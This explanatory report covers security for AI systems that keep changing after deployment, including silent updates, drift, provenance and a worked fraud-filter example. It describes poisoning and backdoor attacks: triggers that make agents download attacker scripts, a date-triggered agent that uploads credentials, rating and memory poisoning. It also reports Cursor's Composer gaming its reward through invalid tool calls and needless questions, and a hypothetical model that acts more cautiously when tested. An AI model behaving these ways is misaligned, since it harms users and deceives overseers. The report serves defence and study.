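# Security practice for AI systems that change after deployment

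## How AI systems change after they are deployed

An adaptive system is an AI system whose behaviour changes after deployment. Common examples include fraud detectors, coding assistants and customer-service chatbots. New training is the best-known cause of change, but an edited instruction, a stored memory or a new document in a database can also alter what a system does. The word *update* covers all of these. Security practice for adaptive systems tries to keep errors and attackers out of updates, and to make sure the people responsible for a system know which version is running.

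Approval procedures mostly assume that a developer trains a model, freezes it, evaluates it and then deploys it. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine what output follows from a given input. To freeze the model, the developer stops adjusting the weights and saves a copy of them, called a checkpoint. Evaluators test that checkpoint, and users receive the same one. The Oxford AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) stresses the importance of this freeze. A regulator can use a test report to learn about the product only because the tested and deployed models are the same, so once the weights change, the report describes an earlier version.

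Suppose a payments company runs a fraud filter that scores every card payment, and the company blocks payments that score above a set threshold. Such filters look for rare events at high speed. *How we built it*, an account by the payments firm Stripe of its own filter, reports that about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and that the filter makes each decision in under 100 milliseconds. Every Monday the company trains a new version on recent payments. The version in service is the incumbent, and the new version is the candidate until it replaces the incumbent. If the company's risk committee approved the filter in January and has not reviewed it since, then by July about 25 candidates have entered service on the basis of tests run on an earlier version.

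### The ways a system changes in service

The operator, the organisation that deploys the system, makes only some of the changes. In the table below, a hosted model is one that runs on a vendor's computers and is reached by customers over the internet. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks.

| Change | Who makes it | How often it can happen | Would the operator notice? |
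|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled retraining | The operator, or a vendor on its behalf | Nightly to yearly | Yes, if it runs the training; otherwise only if the vendor reports it |
| Training on live user feedback | The developer, using customers' reactions | Every few hours | Seldom, if the developer is another company |
| Replacement of a hosted model | The vendor | Every few months, sometimes more often | Retirements, yes; changes behind an unchanged name, often not |
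| Edits to instructions or settings | The operator's staff or the vendor | At any moment | Its own edits, if it logs them; the vendor's, seldom |
| Growth of an agent's memory | The agent, in the course of use | Every session | Only if someone reads the stored entries |
| Changes to documents the system consults | Anyone who can edit the source | At any moment | Only if it tracks the source |

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) describes periodic retraining as the industry's default. The weekly schedule in the example is on the slow side. By 2023, Stripe had cut the training time of its fraud filter to under two hours, and Finextra's *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0* reports that the company trained and evaluated new models daily for an earlier version. Stripe also trains custom models for individual merchants and retrains them as fraud patterns change. This is convenient for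 the merchants, who can leave their own software as it is, but it also means that the model can change without any change on their side.

Training on live feedback shortens the time between updates further. The coding-tool company Cursor turns users' reactions into training signals and releases a new checkpoint as often as every five hours (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*).

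Oxford AIGI worries that this will lead to models that learn continuously while serving people, leaving no frozen version to test. Its essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from six months of conversations. Security researchers discuss software vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting them. Users who object to a refusal usually have a good reason, so it learns to refuse less. It might also learn to recognize formal tests and behave more cautiously during them. None of these changes involves an attack on the model. The same weights hold its skills and its safety training, and new learning can overwrite either. Testing it constantly would also be a problem, because it would learn from the tests too.

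These are thought experiments, and Oxford AIGI wrote in January 2026 that continual learning had not yet reached the leading models at scale. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, June 2026) still described current language models as largely static, because a network that learns new tasks often loses proficiency in old ones. Cursor's practice also falls short of the imagined case, since the company briefly freezes each checkpoint to run its own tests before release. But the argument still applies at that speed. A checkpoint every five hours would mean more than 30 a week, so by the end of a month-long outside evaluation, the model being evaluated could have more than a hundred successors.

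The vendor of a hosted model decides when it changes. Customers request a model by name, but the name may be an alias that the vendor can point to a different model. For instance, OpenAI's *Changelog* records that requests for "gpt-5.6" go to a model named "gpt-5.6-sol". *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that one DeepSeek name, "deepseek-chat", covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. It also scored nine providers on what they disclose. All nine offered dated or versioned names, but only five documented a way to stay on one fixed version. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering requests was the one evaluated for safety. The scores are based on public documents and ordinary customer access, so a provider may keep better records internally than its score suggests.

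An operator who only reads the answers may well miss a change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a more sensitive test. Every hour for more than four months, the test sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) and recorded the probabilities returned for the first fragment of the reply. A lasting shift in those probabilities suggested that something behind the endpoint had changed. The test flagged 37 suspected changes, a little under one per endpoint per year, and none at OpenAI. Of these, 34 affected models whose weights are public, where users might expect the most stability. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or serving software, and no provider confirmed a specific change, though one, Nebius AI, replied that it makes changes regularly. The method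 also works only on endpoints that return the probabilities, which were 23% of the reachable endpoints on one large gateway.

Some of these changes are accidental. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites three faults in how Anthropic served its Claude models in 2025. One of them misrouted up to 16% of requests while the interface customers used stayed the same.

Edits to instructions need no training and can take effect immediately. Most chatbots receive a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes the user's messages. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X encountered a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, attributed two of the incidents to rogue employees and one to a bad update.

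Changing a system's settings can also change its behavior, even if its weights stay the same. Goemans and colleagues point to a small model that matched larger ones, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, once it could use more computing for each answer. A test at one setting may therefore understate what the same weights can do at another. In the fraud filter, the obvious setting is the threshold. If the company lowers it slightly, the filter blocks more payments with the same checkpoint.

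Changes to memory and reference documents also leave the model's weights unchanged. A support agent at the payments company might store a note that a certain customer travels often, and later approve a foreign payment because of it. If the filter consults a list of trusted merchants, anyone who can edit the list can change which payments pass. Oxford AIGI separates such cases from changes to weights because an operator can delete a harmful document once they find it, but nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

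### Why freezing the system is no complete answer

An operator who approves one version of a hosted model and forbids all changes can keep that version only until the provider retires it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants, and sometimes as little as two weeks for previews. It will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026. Dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will follow on 14 January 2027, after three months' notice.

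Operators who hold their own weights can keep them frozen indefinitely, but the data the system receives will keep changing. Drift is a gradual change in that data, or in how well the system performs on it. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025), a survey, describes fraudsters who adjust their techniques over months, with no immediate sign that the model is catching less fraud. It also describes fraud patterns that return each year with sales such as Black Friday, and sudden shifts when new tactics appear overnight.

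*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested a fraud detector over four successive periods. Without retraining, the detector's F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of fraud caught with the share of alarms that were correct. Retraining helped, but the best retrained version still scored only 0.22 in the last period. Part of the fall may have occurred because fraud became rarer in the data, which makes it harder to detect. *DRIFT* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that detect web addresses generated by malware. Models trained on recent data had low error rates at first but degraded within a year or two.

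Input drift does not always make a model less accurate. Dasari examined a public set of 590,000 transactions in which 190 of 428 recorded features had shifted by the midpoint, and found no consistent loss of accuracy. Dasari's simulations give some reason to retrain on a fixed schedule rather than wait for an alarm, even though retraining takes computing and staff time, as Cash App's *When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model* points out. For models that stay frozen between retrainings, a fixed schedule beat two kinds of alarm by roughly 9 to 16 percentage points of accuracy on synthetic data when the change was abrupt or gradual. Alarms did better only when old patterns kept coming back. One kind, which fired when the error rate crossed a threshold, used most of its allowed retrainings on noise before the real change arrived.

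Those simulations used a simple model and revealed the right answer immediately after each prediction. Fraud can take much longer to confirm, because customers may take months to dispute a payment. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that payment companies commonly observe outcomes for 120 days or more when they evaluate a fraud model. A company can therefore retrain every week and still not know until May how well January's candidate models worked.

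A frozen system also gives attackers a fixed target. This matters most for systems that take requests in ordinary language. Developers protect these systems with guardrails, which are rules and filters that control which prompts the system answers. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026), Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proved that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt, meaning text written to get round them. The proof extends Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement.

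Vassilev models the guardrails as a checker that takes a statement about a prompt, together with a proposed proof, and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof holds. Any policy has infinitely many prompts to block, because adding a harmless sentence to the front of a forbidden prompt makes another forbidden prompt. For any number *n*, the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n*" is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, because only finitely many programs have length *n* or less and each outputs at most one prompt.

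Suppose the checker could confirm the statement for just one prompt. Then someone could write a program that searches through all prompts and proofs in order and prints the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. This program needs only a fixed amount of code and the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits. For large *n*, the program is far shorter than *n* bits, but it prints a prompt that no program that short can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never confirm the statement, even where it is true.

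The theorem applies to AI systems of any design that contain information their owners want to keep from people who prompt them. A second version covers real systems, which limit the length of prompts. The number of possible prompts is then finite, but far too large for anyone to test them all. Formally, the theorem shows only that the checker cannot confirm a statement about the length of programs. Vassilev takes a further step in concluding that some prompts will get past any working policy. The proof does not show attackers how to find such prompts, or estimate how many exist or how long a search would take. It covers attacks through prompts, not poisoned training data or stolen weights. It also does not apply to the fraud filter, which receives payment records and no written requests.

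NIST used the proof in June 2026 to argue against "one and done" security. It wants red teams, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, to search constantly for new adversarial prompts, and developers to update the guardrails against the ones they find. It also wants operators to be ready to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The goal is to make finding a working prompt cost more than attackers can afford. The theorem supports the claim that no set of guardrails is ever finished, but it doesn't show that frequent updates will make attacks too expensive. Vassilev offers a sensible argument that they will, since a prompt that beat the old rules may fail against the new ones, but no measurements.

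### The path of an update

Constant updating creates more chances for something to go wrong, so each update needs to go through steps that let people check it. For the fraud filter, the company first collects recent payments and any fraud reports that have arrived so far. It trains a candidate model on this data and tests it against the current one, and then a person or a fixed rule approves or rejects the candidate. If the candidate is approved, the company releases it, perhaps to a small share of payments at first. An edited instruction or a new reference document skips the training step, but it can do just as much harm, and the other steps apply to it too. Once the update is live, the company monitors its performance and adds the payments it blocks or lets through to the data for the following Monday's update.

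## How harmful data and feedback enter an update

The payments company's filter learns from payments it has already screened, so anyone who makes a payment or reports one as fraud has some influence on the next update. Attackers can abuse this influence through data poisoning, which means placing false or malicious examples in the data a system learns from or consults. For example, fraudsters might run hundreds of small, undisputed purchases through a merchant they control until the filter learns to approve its payments, then charge stolen cards through it.

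The company's usual accuracy test could easily miss this. The test payments come from the same stream as the training payments, and a filter that fails on one merchant among thousands still gets nearly the same score. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a particular phrase or date. It is even harder to find, because a test that never includes the trigger will not reveal it.

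### Training data

An attacker may be able to poison a language model's training data just by publishing text where the developer will collect it. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict text from huge collections gathered mostly from the public web. Earlier research assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of this data, which for the largest models would be an impractical amount of text.

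Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute challenged that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). The largest learned from 260 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

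The team measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents had no such effect. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Larger models see more clean text but need fewer examples to learn, and the two effects seem to roughly cancel.

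The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. When Souly and colleagues raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack still worked about as well. An operator therefore can't rely on adding clean data to an update to offset the poisoned examples in it.

Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, however, and the study did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that issue computer commands. Some of the pretraining documents, written like routine technical notes, stated that certain file paths called for a command to download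 and run a script from an attacker's address. The trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name, so a user could activate the backdoor with an ordinary request.

With poison at 0.1% of the pretraining data, the largest agent issued the malicious command on 92.7% of test prompts that contained the trigger, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. A prompt counted as a success if the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts, on the grounds that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times. The poisoned agents never issued the command on a separate set of ordinary tasks. Capability tests did not reveal the poisoning either. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3%.

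However, 0.1% of this training set is about 500,000 documents of the length the team used, far more than 250. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with a different trigger, a string of rare characters, and the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. This was a single training run, and another run with 20 times as much poisoned data reached only 0.8%. The result therefore shows that a small amount of poisoned data can have some effect, but gives little indication of how large that effect is.

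Larger models sometimes retain less of the poison. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) used posts in public discussions to make models favour one of two named entities. Clean post-training left about 40% of the shift in a model with 65 million parameters, but under 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. The difference from backdoors may arise because a general preference shows up in everyday answers, where clean examples can correct it, while clean examples almost never contain a backdoor's trigger. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on how far its training has progressed. The figure of 250 documents is therefore not a safe limit for other models or kinds of attack. All four studies concern language models, and a fraud filter trained on payment records may respond differently.

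### User feedback

Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in March 2016, learned partly from its conversations with users. Some users got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day.

Many developers train on users' ratings of answers, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so an attacker needs only an ordinary account to influence training. The attacker can choose the prompts and rate the answers, but can't write the answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attacker who asks a model to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, and gives a thumbs-up whenever it picks the false one. The developer later trains on these ratings along with those from other users.

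The main experiments used a model with 7 billion parameters and 2,000 rated examples, of which 200 were poisoned. One attack promoted a false description of an imaginary animal called a "wag". The model chose this description in 5% of multiple-choice tests before training and in 51% to 65% afterwards, depending on how the attacker worded the prompts. In a test with false financial news, the attack still succeeded 73% of the time with only 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 honest ones, compared with 34% with no poison. As with training data, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. The models' scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same.

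The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. The model usually went back to what it had known before, and even when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, the false claim appeared in only 16% of answers. A second common training method also weakened the effect. Insecure code was an important exception. With the standard 200 poisoned examples, 60% of the model's open-ended programming answers left out a basic security check that confirms a program is talking to the right server. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a habit the model already has is easier than teaching it a new fact. Coding assistants are more exposed than the multiple-choice results alone would suggest, because insecure code is common in their training data and users may accept it if it runs.

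*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends that operators record who submitted each rating and when. Ratings that arrive at fixed intervals, or surge from a single region, suggest an automated campaign. Operators can also check whether less safe answers are getting better ratings. The proposals are sensible, but the paper does not test them, and a campaign of a few hundred ratings spread over several weeks might not stand out.

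### Agent memory and reference documents

To poison an agent's memory, an attacker has to get the agent to read something, such as an email, a web page or a shared file, and save part of it. For example, the payments company's support agent might read an email falsely claiming that refunds to a certain account need no further checks. If the agent saves this as company policy, it may follow it in later conversations, even after the email is gone.

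Poisoned memories can change a model's responses, but testing the same model with an empty memory would not reveal the problem. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that ten agents got 91% to 97% of tasks right without poisoned memories. With poisoned memories and no defences, 55% to 67% of responses shifted toward the attacker's goal.

Such rates depend heavily on the test. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that one widely cited attack, which planted its entries over 95% of the time, was mostly evaluated under idealized conditions. Planting an entry is also different from getting the agent to act on it. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured both in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, using 3,240 test cases on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, running the same underlying model.

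Attackers planted a memory entry in 34% of cases on OpenClaw and 67% on Hermes. Of the planted entries, 17% of those on OpenClaw and 65% of those on Hermes affected a later session. Averaged across attack types, the success rate for both stages combined was roughly 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes. OpenClaw consults its memory only when it runs a search, while Hermes saves information more readily and loads its memory into every session. Hermes's approach helps an agent remember useful information but also makes it easier to poison.

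Filters built to catch malicious instructions stop only some attacks. The best one that Dash and colleagues tested caught 84% of attacks with obvious signs, such as an explicit command to remember something, and raised false alarms on 1% of harmless inputs. It caught only 42.5% of attacks that looked like ordinary information. One such attack was a line in a network guide saying that staff should re-enter their passwords at an outside address to stay connected. The wording is suspicious only to a reader who knows that the address doesn't belong to the company.

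The design of the memory system matters too. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) put one poisoned item into a tool's output and followed it through 155 task sequences with five memory systems. Depending on the memory system, a basic attack changed at least one later task in 15% to 46% of the sequences that stayed within one area of work, such as banking. After the researchers used another model to refine the attack's wording, the range rose to 30% to 71%.

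The poison also spread, because an agent that acted on a poisoned memory sometimes saved a record of what it had done, which became another poisoned entry. In the most affected system, about 40% of the sessions that retrieved poison under the basic attack retrieved at least one of these later entries. An operator who deletes only the original entry may therefore leave others behind.

A long history of harmless conversations made the attack less effective, because the system could retrieve many other entries instead of the poisoned one. When Yang and colleagues first loaded about 50 past conversations, the attack changed at most 5.3% of later tasks in any system, and none in one system. But in the system with the 5.3% rate, 45% of sequences had at least one affected task, because small rates add up over many tasks.

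Reference documents carry a similar risk, but an attacker who can edit the source doesn't have to get the agent to save anything. Zhang and colleagues suggest logging the source of every added document and watching for bursts of additions, deletions or near-copies. For the fraud filter's list of trusted merchants, the log would need to show who added each merchant.

### The update channel

An attacker who controls the update itself doesn't need to get anything past the developer. They might publish a poisoned model, take over an automated training job, or replace a model file in the registry from which operators download new versions. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) treats updates as a separate security problem from first installation. Operators often review a new product with some care and then let its updates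 install automatically.

A dishonest publisher could release an agent that starts stealing credentials on a set date, as Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) show in *SilentCall*. They fine-tuned agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters to behave normally until the system date reached 2026. From then on, the agents did the requested work but also uploaded the user's credentials to the attacker. This happened on at least 99.6% of requests, and in the main tests the agents' replies never mentioned it. The poisoned versions of the larger model averaged within a percentage point of the original across 18 benchmarks. An operator who tested such an agent in 2025 would have found no problem, and the theft would have begun on 1 January 2026 without another update.

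In 161 further training runs, the researchers varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. Models never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up almost half of the data, but commonly learned it from about 1,000 upwards. This agrees with Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, although this more complicated behaviour required more of them. Clean examples still affected the results because they taught the model when to keep the behaviour hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored models also uploaded credentials on ordinary requests, which would make them easier to catch.

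A digital signature confirms who issued a file and that nobody has altered it since, so it can expose a swapped file in a registry. It doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker. Pallakonda and colleagues had more success with a monitor that inspects each action before it runs. It caught every malicious upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate actions, but every attack in the test was the same upload, so it is unclear how well the monitor would handle others.

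Harmful data can also enter through the tests used to approve updates. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on a system that rewrites its own instructions to score better on a benchmark. The benchmark had been poisoned with tasks that were easier to complete without checking servers' security certificates. The system gave itself a standing instruction to skip the check, so a rising test score was a sign of the attack. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for unrelated tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

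### Harmful updates without an attacker

A system can also learn the wrong thing from data that nobody has tampered with. When a fraud filter blocks a payment, the company usually never finds out whether the payment was fraudulent. If the filter wrongly blocks a certain group of customers, the data for the next update will contain few legitimate payments from them to correct the mistake.

Cursor's live training is a well-documented example of such a loop. The company first used it for Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives a simplified version of the reward, the number that training is designed to increase. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability *p*, the average reward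 for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

Composer, which edits files and runs commands, is harder to score. As Jackson and colleagues describe the process, Cursor collects billions of tokens of users' interactions with the current checkpoint and turns their reactions into rewards. It then adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Cursor releases the new checkpoint if its tests find no significant regressions, meaning cases that the new checkpoint handles worse than the current one. It keeps the cycle to about five hours because users' reactions to an old checkpoint are a less reliable guide for training a newer one.

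Cursor ran an A/B test of Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different users. With live training, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. The company published no sample sizes or margins of error. SpaceX has since bought Cursor and renamed it Grok Build (DevOps.com, *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build*, December 2026).

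The training also taught Composer to game its reward by earning a better score without doing better work. In the first case, Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. A failed task lowered the reward, but an invalid call removed the example from training, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. In its account, Cursor does not explain how it discovered the problem.

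In the second case, part of Composer's reward depended on the quality of its edits, and it received no penalty for code it never wrote. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Such questions are often useful, so no single conversation would have looked like a fault, but the share of responses that contained edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

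Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of gaming, but argue that it also makes gaming harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users want their work done and will object, so each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". This is plausible for faults that users can see, since someone who asks for an edit and gets a broken command will probably complain.

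But neither of Cursor's cases supports the stronger claim that users expose gaming faster than simulations do. In the first, Cursor threw away the relevant examples, so users' complaints about them could not affect the reward. In the second, the reward already drew on real users and still favoured unnecessary questions. Cursor found the problem by tracking a separate measure, the rate of edits, which it could also have tracked in a simulation. It published no comparison of how quickly each approach reveals faults.

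The argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want, and users may not know what they should object to. They can like an answer that is bad for them, as happened with OpenAI's overly flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. They may take months to notice a missing security check, whereas Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, but clearer because users will judge a finished result. Live users provide useful extra evidence, but an operator still needs measures that are not part of the reward.

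### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act addresses feedback loops and deliberate poisoning in high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. If a system continues to learn after it enters service, its developers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs, and take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain. The wrongly blocked customers in the fraud example are the kind of problem this rule is meant to prevent.

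The article separately requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data or pre-trained components. Pre-trained components would include a downloaded model like the one in *SilentCall*. Poisoned memories fall more naturally under the general duty to resist interference, because an agent's memory is not a training set. It is less clear how the rule applies to someone who uses the rating buttons as the developer allows but deliberately gives misleading ratings.

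Many of the systems described here would probably fall outside Article 15. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but excludes systems that detect financial fraud, and it does not name coding assistants. Even for the systems it covers, the article sets no limit on poisoned data and requires no particular test. Batzolis and colleagues compared the Act with two other governance frameworks and found that most of the required evidence concerns distribution and deployment, while developers make the most consequential decisions earlier, including which data to train on.

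## Recording where training data came from

Operators often discover poisoned data only after training several checkpoints on them. They then have to find all other data from the same source and every model trained on data from that source. To find the other data, they can use data provenance, the record of where data came from, who handled them and how they changed. Lineage links each source to every model version trained on it, which lets operators identify the affected models.

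### What to write down when data arrive

Suppose the payments company buys payment records from a data supplier, to help its fraud filter judge small shops that it rarely sees. A batch arrives on 4 March 2026, and the company makes this entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | The supplier, which gathered the payments from 2,000 small shops |
| Dates | Payments from 1 to 28 February; delivery on 4 March |
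| Collector | The shops' card terminals; a named engineer took delivery |
| Licence | Fraud detection only, until the end of 2028 |
| Consent | Shops told cardholders that their data help to prevent fraud |
| Transformations | Converted amounts to euros; removed 312 duplicates from 40,000 records |
| Digests | One for the file as delivered, one for the cleaned file |
| Signatures | The supplier's on the delivered file, the engineer's on the cleaned one |

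The licence and consent entries are there mainly for legal reasons. When a licence runs out or a customer withdraws consent, the company has to find the affected records and remove them from future training, just as it would with poisoned ones. The list of transformations helps explain odd values. If some payments look a hundred times too large, someone can check whether they arrived that way or the currency conversion went wrong.

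### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code of fixed length, called a digest. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same digest, but changing a single payment in the file from €10 to €100 gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given SHA-256 digest, and trial and error would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

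The company computes a digest of the data file when it arrives and again just before training. If the two match, nobody has altered the file in between. Cleaning the data changes the digest, so the cleaned file needs its own. If the company also keeps the cleaning code, anyone can rerun it on the original file and confirm that the result matches the cleaned file's digest.

An attacker who can replace both the file and its recorded digest would still go unnoticed. One remedy is an append-only log, where staff can add entries but not remove them. Each entry includes the digest of the one before, so if someone edits an old entry, it no longer matches the digest in the next. An attacker could hide the edit by rewriting every later entry too, but staff could detect that by checking the log against a signed copy of the latest digest kept somewhere else.

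A digital signature shows who vouched for a file. The supplier keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to sign the digest, and the company uses the public key to check the signature. *Sentry* (2025) describes how Sigstore, an open-source signing framework, computes the digest of the content and then signs it. The same procedure works for datasets and models. A valid signature means that someone with the supplier's private key signed this exact file. That person may have stolen the key, and even an honest supplier may have signed the file without knowing what was in it.

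### From the data to the model file

Lineage adds an entry for each training run that lists the digests of the data files, the starting checkpoint, the training code and settings, and the digest of the resulting checkpoint. The entry includes the starting checkpoint because many developers continue training from existing weights, and a model can inherit a fault from data used only to train an earlier checkpoint. To trace a bad batch, the operator applies one rule repeatedly: a checkpoint is affected if its training data includes the batch or if it started from an affected checkpoint.

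The same rule would help with agent memory, where Yang and colleagues found that one poisoned entry can lead to others. If each entry recorded which earlier entries the agent had retrieved when writing it, an operator could delete a poisoned entry along with all the entries it led to.

The chain then has to continue to the file that runs. A large model is usually a directory of files, and the OpenSSF Model Signing specification covers the directory by signing digests of the individual files. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that the chip maker NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way, but that operators still have to set up the check on downloaded models by hand. A signature gives no protection unless it is checked. An add-on for Kubernetes, a common system for running software across many machines, verifies a model's signature before the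 model starts, and the software company Red Hat ships a version of it. Batzolis and colleagues report that many models have no signature, and blame the lack of widely adopted standards.

Size is another obstacle. The largest models exceed a terabyte, and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that hashing them on ordinary processors is too slow to repeat at every stage of a model's life. It proposes using graphics chips instead. Every transformation of a model also requires a new digest and signature. One common transformation is quantization, which stores the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Batzolis and colleagues note that a model can appear harmless at full precision and behave differently once quantized. Checking the signature on the original does not verify the quantized copy that an operator runs.

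A model signature covers the model's files but not the data used to train it. To record that data, a publisher can supply an AI bill of materials, a list of what went into the model in a format that software can read. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) notes that one such format, CycloneDX, describes both models and datasets and has become the international standard ECMA-424. A draft before the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, would cover the whole path from training data to a model's outputs.

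For now, though, a bill of materials is only the publisher's claim. Batzolis and colleagues warn that attackers can forge one, or alter provenance records to disguise poisoned data. Too much detail can also show attackers which systems and components to target. A signature shows who wrote the bill, but not whether the model was trained on the listed data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes schemes that would provide stronger evidence, in which a developer commits to a dataset before training and then proves that every training step used only that data. The paper lists these schemes as research directions, not as something buyers can ask for today.

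### Tracing a poisoned batch

On Friday 17 April the supplier calls the payments company to say that one of its own employees added 600 false records to the 4 March batch. The records make payments at three shops look legitimate and undisputed. The supplier signed the file afterwards without knowing about them, so the digest and the signature are both valid, and the payments company has to rely on its lineage records.

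The company trains its filter every Monday on data that arrived in the previous four weeks. It normally starts from the previous week's weights, but on 13 April the engineers changed the filter's design and started from scratch. The lineage shows the following.

| Checkpoint | Started from | Batch in its training data? | Affected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 23 February | No | No |
| 9 March | 2 March | Yes | Yes |
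| 16 March | 9 March | Yes | Yes |
| 23 March | 16 March | Yes | Yes |
| 30 March | 23 March | Yes | Yes |
| 6 April | 30 March | No | Yes, through its starting weights |
| 13 April | New weights | No | Possibly, through payments that affected filters approved |

The checkpoint of 13 April, now in service, is the difficult one. It was not trained on the batch and inherited no weights, but it was trained on payments screened between mid-March and mid-April, when affected filters were approving payments at the three shops too readily. Disputes arrive late, so some of those payments are fraudulent but still labelled legitimate in the data.

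The safest version to return to is the one from 2 March, the last with no link to the batch, but it is six weeks old and was not trained on the latest kinds of fraud. The company could reasonably keep the April version for a few days instead, if a person reviews every payment at the three shops. In this example, it returns to the 2 March version and immediately trains a replacement from that checkpoint, leaving out the batch and every payment at the three shops that an affected filter approved. It can identify those payments because it recorded which checkpoint screened each one.

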